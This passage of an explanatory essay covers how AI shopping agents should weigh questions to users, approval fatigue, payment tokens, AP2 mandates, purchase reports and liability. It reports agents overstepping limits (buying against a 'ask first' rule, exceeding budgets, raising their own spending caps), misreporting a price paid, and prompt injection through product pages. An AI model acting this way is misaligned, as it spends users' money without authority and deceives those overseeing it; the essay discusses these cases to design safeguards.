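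Some losses shouldn't be given a dollar value. The $500 for an allergic reaction is an invented figure, and the formula treats it like any other cost. If the agent raised its estimate of p for the bars from 95% to 99.95%, the expected benefit of asking would fall to about 25 cents, and the agent would buy them without asking. Nobody can tell 99.8% from 99.95% by reading a product page, yet the decision changes between the two. Even if 99.95% were right, a company whose agents made a million such purchases would deliver about 500 unsafe boxes.

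Allergies and other hard constraints should therefore be fixed rules, outside the calculation. A fixed rule can still let the agent ask the user. For example, the agent might never buy food with an unclear allergen label unless the user has seen the label and approved it. Zhou and colleagues also propose studying checks that would be mandatory for high-stakes actions, even when the system's confidence is high.

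### Choosing the moment and the wording

Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent through a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Each person did this once with a single check at the end and once with checks at points that a model had chosen to save time. In the shopping task, where the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, the earlier checks made the task 17% faster, saving about 48 seconds. Overall, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the earlier checks.

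Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Across the three tasks, the extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early, but made people 4.5% slower when it came late, because there was little left to redo. For groceries, this suggests asking first about items that other choices depend on, such as the burgers before the buns. The simulated agent got 87.5% of shopping steps right, so only about a third of its eight-step orders would contain no mistake. A more accurate agent would need fewer checks.

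Asking before checkout is also useful for items that might run out later, when a shop worker will need a quick answer. The answer only matters if the item runs out, so the agent should multiply the question's value by the chance of that happening. If the cake has a 20% chance of selling out, a question that would otherwise be worth $4 is worth 80 cents, which still exceeds the 50-cent cost of asking. At 5%, it is worth 20 cents, and the agent should not ask. Asking about every item in advance would require the kind of hypothetical decisions that annoyed shoppers in Baymard's tests.

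Grouping questions saves the user's attention if the interruption itself takes up much of it. Suppose each message takes 40 cents' worth of attention, plus 10 cents' worth for each question. Three messages with one question each take $1.50 worth of attention, while one message with all three takes 70 cents' worth. An added question still takes 10 cents' worth of attention, so the user gains nothing from a question about tomatoes that is worth only 10 cents.

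The message should give a default and a deadline. The agent could write: "The chocolate cake has sold out. The closest nut-free one is vanilla and takes the order to $83. At 6 pm I'll order it and drop the kitchen roll, unless you'd rather have the plainer cake or no cake." The user can then reply in two words if they disagree and ignore the message otherwise. The deadline should leave the agent enough time to act on the answer before the delivery slots fill up.

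### How many questions are enough

Language models can attempt a version of Horvitz's calculation. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model listed what the user might want, gave each possibility a probability, and predicted how each answer to a question would change its final choice. It asked only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. In tests with two models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions.

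A cap on the number of questions is cruder but easier to enforce. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps on eight AI models in online shopping and in customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Another model played the user, starting with a vague request and giving details only when asked. In a shopping task, the simulated user might request milk and cream without mentioning a dietary requirement, a package size or a maximum price.

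The researchers wanted to measure how tiring the questions were as well as how many there were. Each question costs one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. An AI judge rates readability r from 0 to 20 and value v from 0 to 10, so the total cost of a question is

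1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A clear question about a shopper's size, with r = 18 and v = 9, imposes a burden of 1.2 units. The burden rises to 2 units for an equally clear question about a price shown on the product page, where v = 1.

Two professional annotators then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value of the questions alone predicted their judgement 74% of the time, while the number of words predicted it only 57% of the time. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do, which gives some support for grouping several good questions in one message.

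The table compares each cap with unlimited asking. The reward is the benchmark's score for the task, out of 100.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The capped agents kept 86–94% of the total reward, but this overstates how well the caps work, because agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts only the reward gained by asking. A cap of one question loses about half of that gain, and a cap of three loses a fifth. Questions beyond the third still added some reward, but only about half as much per unit of attention as questions did on average.

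Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. The researchers also tried an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method, which didn't reduce that demand at all and lowered the reward by two points. But in their version, the agent asked when it expected to learn enough about the user, whereas the original method considered how much the answer would improve the final choice. Learning which tomatoes someone prefers may be as informative as learning which cake they prefer, but only the cake matters much. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

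The number of questions an agent asked didn't predict how much it gained from them. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of user attention deducted three reward points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A designer should set the cap on questions for each model separately, and probably raise it when switching to a better one.

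Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also had agents review each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Reviewing questions without that record made the results worse. Even with the record, agents sometimes mistook an option on a product page for the shopper's choice. An agent in iPrefBench made a similar mistake when it bought a pink tumbler because the shop had preselected pink.

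In the shopping tasks, asking too little was a bigger problem than asking too much. The simulated shoppers withheld about seven requirements on average, and even agents with no cap on questions learned only 31% of them. The shoppers were deliberately unforthcoming, so the results might differ with people who volunteer more. The caps also exempted any confirmation that the shop's own rules required, so they can't be used to decide how often a user should approve purchases.

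### Users who misspeak or change their minds

The calculation assumes the user's answer is correct and final. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, takes tasks from online shopping and from retail and airline customer service, and changes the opening request so that it differs from what the simulated user wants. The user may omit a requirement, believe something false, give a wrong value or word the request confusingly.

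These users also have limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When it runs out, the agent has to act on what it already knows. Users can also change their minds as their patience falls or because a question made them reconsider, and they don't tell the agent everything that changed. A parent asked about cake flavours might decide that cupcakes would be easier but answer only "vanilla".

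In tests using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent that never asked the user questions succeeded in 53% of shopping tasks, while the best agent that did ask succeeded in 58%. The gap was much wider in retail customer service (50% against 72%) and airline customer service (47% against 59%). The researchers suggest that questions help more when the agent's actions change orders or bookings, because misunderstandings then have worse consequences.

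Asking badly can be worse than not asking. One published method succeeded in only 46% of the shopping tasks, seven percentage points below the agent that never asked. Agents generally targeted their questions poorly, and even the best at this directed only 46% of its shopping questions at something it still needed to know. Tasks became harder for every method when users changed their minds, though less so for methods that asked well.

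Such misunderstandings also occur outside simulations. The researchers examined 16,596 conversations from ten weeks on a real AI agent platform. Among the sessions that two AI judges classified the same way, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. These sessions needed more actions from the agent and received lower ratings. The platform isn't specifically for shopping, so the rate for grocery orders could be quite different.

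These results are a reason for a shopping agent to say what it has understood as well as ask for the missing detail. If it says "A vanilla cake for Saturday, instead of the chocolate one", the parent has a chance to mention the cupcakes. Answers also become less reliable over time. The agent can fairly safely act on a yes given on Monday to a cake for Saturday, but a preference the user gave last spring is only evidence about p.

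### Whether to confirm every purchase

Meta requires British users of Muse to approve each purchase. Many designers would regard this as the safe choice, but critics argue that frequent confirmations train people to approve without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which users "stop paying close attention to what they are approving".

Tests of Operator, OpenAI's first shopping agent, provide some evidence for asking users to confirm actions. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that before release, OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that needed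 it, and a later version asked before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests.

The 90% figure is so close to 92% that it may depend on users catching every mistake they are shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

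The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They were working on a practice project where they had little to lose, and someone spending their own money might read more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for an automatic check that caught 89% of the same commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so people look closely at some kinds of approval.

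Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a human reviewer tires. Turan labelled 125 actions by a programming agent, including many difficult cases, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. An AI guard scores the risk of each action, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. In the simulation, the person makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Someone whose limit is 25 reviews is 60% reliable by the 45th.

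| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the user every request was always worse than sending somewhat fewer, because routine requests used up attention that should have gone to dangerous ones. The safest share to send was still about two-thirds, so the model isn't evidence for asking rarely. But the set contained an unusual number of dangerous actions, and the guard was weak. The best share would presumably be much lower for a grocery order made up mostly of routine items such as salt and kitchen roll.

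Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest seller could similarly hide an expensive extra among a series of trivial choices.

All of this follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. Turan also assumed that wrongly allowing a forbidden action was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review. With that weighting, and before allowing for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer. This is another argument for handling allergies with a fixed rule, because a very large penalty for rare disasters can lead the agent to ask about nearly everything. Reviewers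 may also disagree about what is risky. When Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45.

The information in a confirmation request may matter as much as how often the requests appear. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke an instruction the user had given earlier. In many of these, the final step looked harmless by itself, such as sending an approved person a file that contained forbidden data.

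| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

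Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. The fuller requests also took about twice as long to read, which raises c. The extra reading time is worthwhile for the cake but not for the salt.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence for fatigue comes from long series of small requests. Approving a weekly order once means 52 decisions a year, while approving 30 items separately each week means 1,560. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to a person. Shimizu and colleagues found that checking the evidence behind a purchase reduced overreach with far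 fewer interruptions than confirming everything. For groceries, a sensible arrangement is for the agent to request one approval per order, show each substitute beside the original item, and ask separate questions only where the calculation or a fixed rule requires them. No one seems to have tested this on people spending their own money.

Inattentive approval also changes the calculation itself. If the user wrongly approves a share m of unacceptable substitutes, the expected loss from asking rises to

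c + (1 − p)[mL + (1 − m)S]

For the cake, asking is still better than buying without asking unless the user misses more than about seven in eight bad substitutes. For the cereal bars, asking is better than leaving them out only if the user misses fewer than about one in ten, and people missed far more than that even with the best request in Hossain and colleagues' study. A question about the bars should therefore show the ingredients and mention the allergy. If the agent can only ask "Is this one OK?", it should leave the bars out.

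## Enforcing limits in the payment system

A rule about asking first protects the user only if the agent follows it, and Operator bought the $31 eggs despite such a rule. A price limit has the same weakness if it exists only in the prompt, the text a model reads before it acts.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

Stating a spending limit in a prompt influences a model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. When JD.com's researchers gave models a maximum budget, about one answer in seven exceeded it. At that rate, a household that orders weekly would go over its limit seven or eight times a year.

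The model also reads text written by strangers. A seller could hide an instruction in a product description, and the model might follow it instead of the user's. This attack is called prompt injection. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a payment standard started by Google, assumes that nobody can currently prevent it and therefore treats every AI model in a transaction as a potential attacker.

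A check outside the model can be a few lines of ordinary code. If the limit is 8,000 cents and the order comes to 8,300, the code refuses the payment, however persuasive the product page was. But the code needs access to the limit. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. Because the user had given it access to the shop weeks earlier, the shop receives a valid access token and completes the sale. The agent's provider never passed on the instruction not to buy. Luitel concludes that someone has to check the rule "where the money moves".

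The agent still needs the limit in advance to plan a basket that fits. If the $80 limit came up only when a payment was refused, the cake might sell out while the agent planned a new basket.

### How a payment token carries a limit

A payment token is a substitute card number. The card network can match it to the real card, but the agent and the shop can't. A bank or network can attach restrictions to a token and can cancel it without replacing the card.

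1. The household approves a token that works only at its usual grocer, for at most $80, until Friday night.
2. The agent enters the token at checkout as if it were a card number.
3. The grocer's payment processor sends the network the token, the grocer's identity and the amount.
4. The network checks the shop, the amount and the date. If all are in order, it looks up the real card and forwards the request to the bank.
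5. The bank checks for fraud and sufficient funds, then approves or declines the payment.

An accidental order for ten cakes would exceed the token's spending limit, and a thief who found the token the following week couldn't use it because it would have expired. But the token would still work for the wrong cake, or for $80 of wine, because card networks usually receive the shop's name and the total, but not a list of the items.

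If each payment is capped at $80, the agent can still place a $95 order by splitting it in two. To prevent this, the network has to keep a running total or make the token work only once. Single-use tokens can cause trouble with groceries, because some shops charge again, or charge a different amount, after a worker has picked the order. The cap can also cause trouble. If a more expensive substitute takes the bill to $80.40, the payment fails, and the household could lose the whole delivery.

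### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro only. It works through dots. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, people have to enter a card only the first time. The wallet then shows them the basket, its price and the chosen card whenever a dot wants to buy something, and they approve the purchase by passing a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a token, with its own number, security code and expiry date, only after these steps.

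The order of these steps is the main improvement on Operator, which could pay as soon as Fowler logged it in. A dot that relies on the wallet has nothing to pay with until the user approves, and it can't supply the user's fingerprint.

But the wallet can't protect a card that a shop has already saved. If a user connects a grocery account with a stored card, only the shop or OpenAI's other safeguards can limit what the dot spends there. A fingerprint also proves only that the user was present, not that they read the basket.

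Shops can also block an agent's purchase. Many retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts and now have to distinguish welcome bots from unwelcome ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI has asked them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method that lets a bot sign its requests so that a website can verify them, but a fraud filter may still reject a valid token. Some companies block agents deliberately. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. An agent should therefore wait for the shop's confirmation before it tells the household that the cake is on its way.

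According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI regards approval of each purchase as a starting point and expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. Users would then approve a rule and never see most of the baskets, so any mistake in the rule would affect every order until someone noticed.

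### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already sets out how such delegation could work. Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user authorised an agent to buy. At launch, it had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Many accounts still use those names.

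The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, meaning it states conditions, or closed, meaning it applies to one particular basket.

| Mandate | What it records | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Allowed shops, acceptable items and quantities | The user | The shop |
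| Closed checkout | The exact basket | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Open payment | Conditions such as a maximum amount, allowed payees and dates | The user | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
| Closed payment | The payee, the amount and the card | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

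The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment token. The shop also signs the basket, which commits the shop to the contents and prices. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the signed basket, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later adds an extended warranty, for example, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the order.

When the user is present, the agent assembles the basket and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without an AI model. The user sees the final basket there, confirms their identity and signs both closed mandates. This is much like ChatGPT Wallet.

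A user who is going to be absent signs before knowing exactly what the agent will buy. The agent restates the request as it understands it, and the user approves a set of conditions, called open mandates, on the trusted surface before leaving. The open mandates contain a key that identifies the agent, so no other software can use them. When the agent finds a basket that seems to fit, it signs the closed mandates itself and submits them with the open ones. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment. They must do these checks in ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers. A shop that can't tell whether the basket meets the conditions can require the user to come back and approve it.

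The sample data in AP2's documentation show how narrow a mandate can be. A user authorises one pair of gold sneakers in a women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent buys them for $199. It could not have bought a silver pair, paid $201 or waited until the next day.

This scheme works less well for groceries. The basket must contain exactly the listed quantity of each item and nothing else. An entry can name several acceptable products, so the household could allow three brands of tomatoes. But the agent couldn't drop the kitchen roll to get back under $80, because that would make the basket invalid, and it couldn't split one list between two shops. If 30 entries each had three acceptable products, the user would have to approve 90 products, which is more work than doing the shopping.

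A payment mandate can also cover repeated purchases, such as weekly ones, with a total budget. The payment companies add up what the agent has spent and refuse any purchase that would exceed the budget. The budget doesn't reset, so a household that wants to spend at most $350 a month would need a new mandate every month.

AP2 also has some gaps in enforcement. The agent's provider may sign in place of the user if the companies checking the mandates have agreed to trust it, but the signature then proves only what the provider recorded. One company may also play every role, which leaves nobody independent to catch its mistakes. An agent must not use one open mandate for several baskets at once, but AP2 only permits payment companies to reject the duplicates and does not require them to. To enforce an $80 limit, a payment company should always reject them.

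### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems for AI agents in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token. Visa Intelligent Commerce lets users set spending limits and conditions, which Visa can enforce using information it receives about the purchase as it happens. Mastercard Agent Pay emphasised the agent's identity more, and Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay.

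Registration keeps out impostors, but a registered agent can still misread a shopping list. A spending limit restricts how much either can spend, but it can't be used to tell them apart.

Visa introduced a way for shops to recognise trusted agents in October 2025. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to record what a user authorised. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

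Compatibility between card networks affects how well users can limit an agent's spending. If a household sets an $80 cap on a Visa card and another $80 cap on a Mastercard, its agent can spend $160. Enforcing a single limit across both cards requires seeing the payments on both, which neither network does by itself.

Banks and shops also need to know what the user authorised, but they don't routinely share this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for sharing it. EMVCo is still collecting comments, so a common method for all cards probably won't be available soon.

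### Sorting one instruction

Suppose the household gives its agent the standing instruction "restock the usual groceries, up to $80, nothing with nuts, ask before replacing the cake". The table shows how much of each clause someone other than the agent could check.

| Clause | Payment system | Shop, using product data | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restock the usual groceries | Whether the seller is a grocer | Whether each item is on an approved list | What has run out, and what counts as usual |
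| Up to $80 | Whether the final amount is $80 or less | Whether the goods alone cost $80 or less | Which of these the household meant |
| Nothing with nuts | Nothing | Ingredients and allergen warnings | Whether possible traces count |
| Ask before replacing the cake | Nothing | Whether the basket contains the original cake | Which alternatives to offer |

The price limit is the easiest clause to enforce, but someone has to interpret it first. If the household meant $80 for the goods alone, a payment system that caps the total charge at $80 would wrongly refuse a $78 basket with $5 delivery.

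The nut allergy matters most, but AP2 has no standard condition for ingredients, although a shop with complete data could check them. The standard conditions cover things like shops, amounts, dates and product numbers. Developers can define new ones if they specify exactly how to evaluate them, and an allergy condition would be a good candidate if a missing ingredient list counted as a failure. Until such a condition exists, the agent has to read the labels and put only safe products on the list of acceptable items. The shop then checks that the cereal bar is on the list, so an unsafe bar would pass if the agent had misread its label and listed it.

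A mandate can enforce most of the clause about the cake. The household lists the original cake as the only acceptable one, and any other cake fails the shop's check. But because quantities must match exactly, a missing cake also blocks the purchase of the tomatoes. The household could instead sign two mandates, one with $25 for the cake and one with $55 for everything else. The total still can't exceed $80, though it may have to include a second delivery fee.

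Even this protects the cake only until checkout, so the agent should still mark it "don't replace". For a weekly order, it is simpler for the user to approve the final basket. Mandates for absent users work better for a single item that may become available at an awkward time, such as a concert ticket.

### Authorisation to spend and authorisation to judge

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, thinks the payments industry is solving the easier half of the problem. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an airline's counteroffer that removes the checked bags. The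 user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

A signed mandate proves what the user approved, but it wouldn't show whether the agent understood the user's instructions or favored a hotel that paid the agent's provider a commission. Wagman also complains that no rule determines who bears the loss, although American Express has promised to cover some errors by agents.

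Defenders of payment limits can reply that a cap works even when the agent's judgement fails, and that nobody needs to understand the agent's reasoning for it to work. The family loses at most $5,000, whether the agent misunderstood the dates, fell for a seller's trick or had an unforeseen fault. AP2 relies on this argument for prompt injection. The agent may choose badly, but the user's conditions limit how bad the outcome can be.

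A spending cap limits how much an agent can waste, but it protects a family less on a holiday than on groceries. An $80 mistake is annoying, while a $5,000 cap may let the agent waste the family's whole holiday fund. Dividing the budget helps if the parts can fail separately. If flights have a $2,000 cap and the family must approve them before the agent books the hotel, choosing the wrong weekend would cost at most $2,000. A cap also limits only the money, so a $4 cereal bar containing nuts would pass every spending check even if it were for someone with a nut allergy.

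Wagman would keep limits but make mandates express more of what the user wants, including trade-offs and reasons to stop and ask. For example, a mandate could say "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A payment system can't check this condition from the amount and the payee, but the check would be possible if the shop's signed basket stated the refund terms in a standard form. The sneaker basket in AP2's sample data already includes "30-day returns", though only as text. With a few standard categories, such as refundable, partly refundable and nonrefundable, a program could compare the terms with the user's condition. The agent would then have asked the family about the flights before buying them.

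Many other preferences will be hard to express as conditions that a payment system can check. "Near the beach" can become a maximum distance, but a hotel 300 metres from the sea may be on the far side of a motorway. Each added condition can also block a good purchase that the user didn't foresee. It makes sense to write conditions against the most harmful mistakes and leave the rest to the agent.

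### Who can raise the limit

All of this assumes that the agent can't change the limit. If it can, the limit is no more binding than an instruction in its prompt. In November 2026, researchers reported that some agents could raise their own spending caps.

The agent must therefore be unable to approve a higher limit itself. It can ask for $83 and explain that the replacement cake costs more, but the user should grant the increase on a screen that the agent doesn't control, with a security check that it can't complete. The payment company should accept the new limit only with proof of that approval, and should not treat a message from the agent that the user agreed as proof.

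The same protection has to cover other changes that can let the agent spend more while the $80 limit stays the same, such as adding a shop, extending an expiry date, connecting a second card or signing another mandate. Reducing what the agent can spend is harmless by comparison, so an agent that notices something odd should be free to lower its own limit or cancel its token without asking anyone.

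An approved increase should also be no larger, and last no longer, than the purchase requires. If the household agrees to $83 for a birthday order, the limit should return to $80 once that order has gone through.

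## Reporting purchases, undoing mistakes and deciding who pays

The report that an agent sends after a purchase affects how much harm a mistake does. An order can pass every payment check and still include the wrong cake. If the household finds out on Thursday evening, it can change the order, but if it finds out when someone opens the box on Saturday, it can get a refund at best.

### What a report should contain

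A report should give what the user requested, what the agent bought, each difference and the reason for it, the full cost, and the deadline for cancelling or returning. For the household's order, it could read:

> Your groceries are ordered for Friday, 5–6 pm. The total is $79.50, including $5 for delivery, and your limit was $80. Four of the 30 items on your list changed:
>
> - Birthday cake: vanilla instead of chocolate, $4 more. The chocolate one sold out and I had no reply by 6 pm. The label lists no nuts or traces of nuts.
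> - Kitchen roll: I left this out to stay under $80.
> - Chopped tomatoes: two tins of another brand, same size. Yours was out of stock.
> - Nut-free cereal bars: a different nut-free bar, which you bought in March. I checked the current label.
>
> You can change or cancel the order until 10 pm on Thursday, or hand any item back to the driver for a refund. I marked the cake and the bars "don't replace", so either could still be missing.

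The 26 unchanged items can go in a separate list so that the cake is easy to notice. The reasons let the household correct a rule as well as a purchase. For example, a parent who reads why the kitchen roll is missing could reply that the $80 was meant to cover only the goods. The agent should record each reason when it makes the choice, since a model asked afterwards can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

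A bad report could read:

> All done! I found great alternatives for a few things that were out of stock and kept you under budget. Your groceries arrive on Friday.

Nothing in this is clearly false, but the household can't tell from it that the cake changed, that there is no kitchen roll, or that someone should check the cereal bars before a child eats one. It also gives no deadline for changes, so the household may miss its chance to make any.

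The agent should send a short update once a worker has picked the order, because the items and the charge can change at that point. The agent's provider needs a record too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends logs of what an agent did, when and why, partly because they could help a company show that the user authorised a purchase.

### Undoing a mistaken purchase

The remedies generally get slower and less certain as time passes, so the user should try them in this order.

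1. Cancel or change the order while the shop still allows it. Changing one item is better than cancelling everything, which could also give up Friday's delivery slot.
2. Reject the item on delivery, if the person at the door knows to look for it.
3. Return the item unused. The user should check who pays for the return and whether the refund includes delivery.
4. Dispute the charge if the shop refuses a refund that it owes. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advises contacting the bank quickly, disputing in writing, revoking the agent's access and keeping screenshots of the transactions.
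5. Change the standing instruction that led to the mistake. A refund for the wrong cake doesn't stop the agent from buying it again next year.

An agent also needs authority to undo a purchase. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), for instance, allow a customer to authorize an agent to start a return. An agent that has accidentally placed the same order twice can reasonably cancel the duplicate without asking. But cancelling the only cake on Thursday night could do more harm than the mistake, so the agent should try to reach the user first.

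If the agent helps with a dispute, it has to describe the problem accurately. For example, it shouldn't report fraud when the user let it buy a cake and the cake was disappointing.

### How reversibility should affect discretion

The option of returning an item also matters before the purchase, because it lowers the expected loss from a wrong choice. In the earlier calculation, L was the loss from buying something unacceptable and S was the loss from going without. Let q be the chance that the user notices the mistake in time and gets the money back, and k the trouble and cost of the return. The loss from an unacceptable purchase then falls from L to

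q(S + k) + (1 − q)L

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a $40 kettle is acceptable. The user loses $45 on an unwanted kettle they can't return and $5 by going without one, and a return costs $4. Asking first takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention, so the expected loss from asking is 0.50 + 0.05 × 5 = $0.75.

| Terms of sale | q | Loss from a wrong kettle | Expected loss if the agent buys | Best choice |
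|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable, prompt report | 0.9 | $12.60 | $0.63 | Buy |
| Returnable, late or vague report | 0.5 | $27.00 | $1.35 | Ask |
| Final sale | 0 | $45.00 | $2.25 | Ask |

With these figures, the agent should buy without asking only if q is above five in six. So under the same returns policy, more discretion can be justified for an agent that reports well than for one that reports badly.

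Grocery purchases are often hard to reverse. UK law gives shoppers 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases, but not food that spoils quickly or goods made to order. A birthday cake with a child's name on it falls under both exceptions. Even a full refund on Saturday afternoon would leave the family without a cake, and a refund can't undo an allergic reaction. For purchases like these, the agent should set q close to zero or follow a fixed rule.

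### When a shop can hold the user to a purchase

If an agent spends $95 despite an $80 limit, it exceeds its actual authority, but the household may still owe the grocer $95. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes it may act for the principal because of the principal's own words or conduct. A household that connects its grocery account, saves a card and lets an agent order for months has given the grocer good reason to accept the next order. The grocer can't know about a limit the household mentioned only to the agent.

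An agent can't create apparent authority just by assuring an unfamiliar shop that its user has approved the purchase, because the assurance has to come from the household. A shop also can't rely on a belief it had reason to doubt. If the order arrives with a signed mandate for at most $80, the shop can hardly claim it believed the agent could spend $95. Showing the shop the limit therefore protects the household legally as well as technically.

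The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a shop may see only a request from a platform it recognises, so its belief may depend on signals the platform chose. In the firm's example, an office worker tells an agent to reorder "the usual printer toner". The agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its configured rules. The new merchant has a weaker case than the household's regular grocer because it has never dealt with the customer.

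Apparent authority might not apply to software that isn't legally an agent, but shops in the United States can rely instead on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It attributes an electronic order to a person if the order was that person's act. The drafters' comments treat a program as a tool of the person using it, and give the example of a computer ordering goods when stock runs low. The Act also allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody has reviewed what they did.

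A user can also become bound by a purchase afterwards through ratification, which means approving an act that exceeded the agent's authority. Approval can be explicit or implied by conduct. If a parent reads that the cake is vanilla and costs $4 more, then serves it on Saturday, the household has accepted the purchase and must pay for it.

A user can ratify a purchase only if they know the material facts, which is another reason for the agent to report accurately. Operator told Geoffrey Fowler that his $31.43 eggs had cost $19.68, so eating them would not have shown that he accepted the higher price. Keeping an item is also weak evidence that the user would have agreed to it in advance, as with grocery substitutes.

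### Errors in automated transactions

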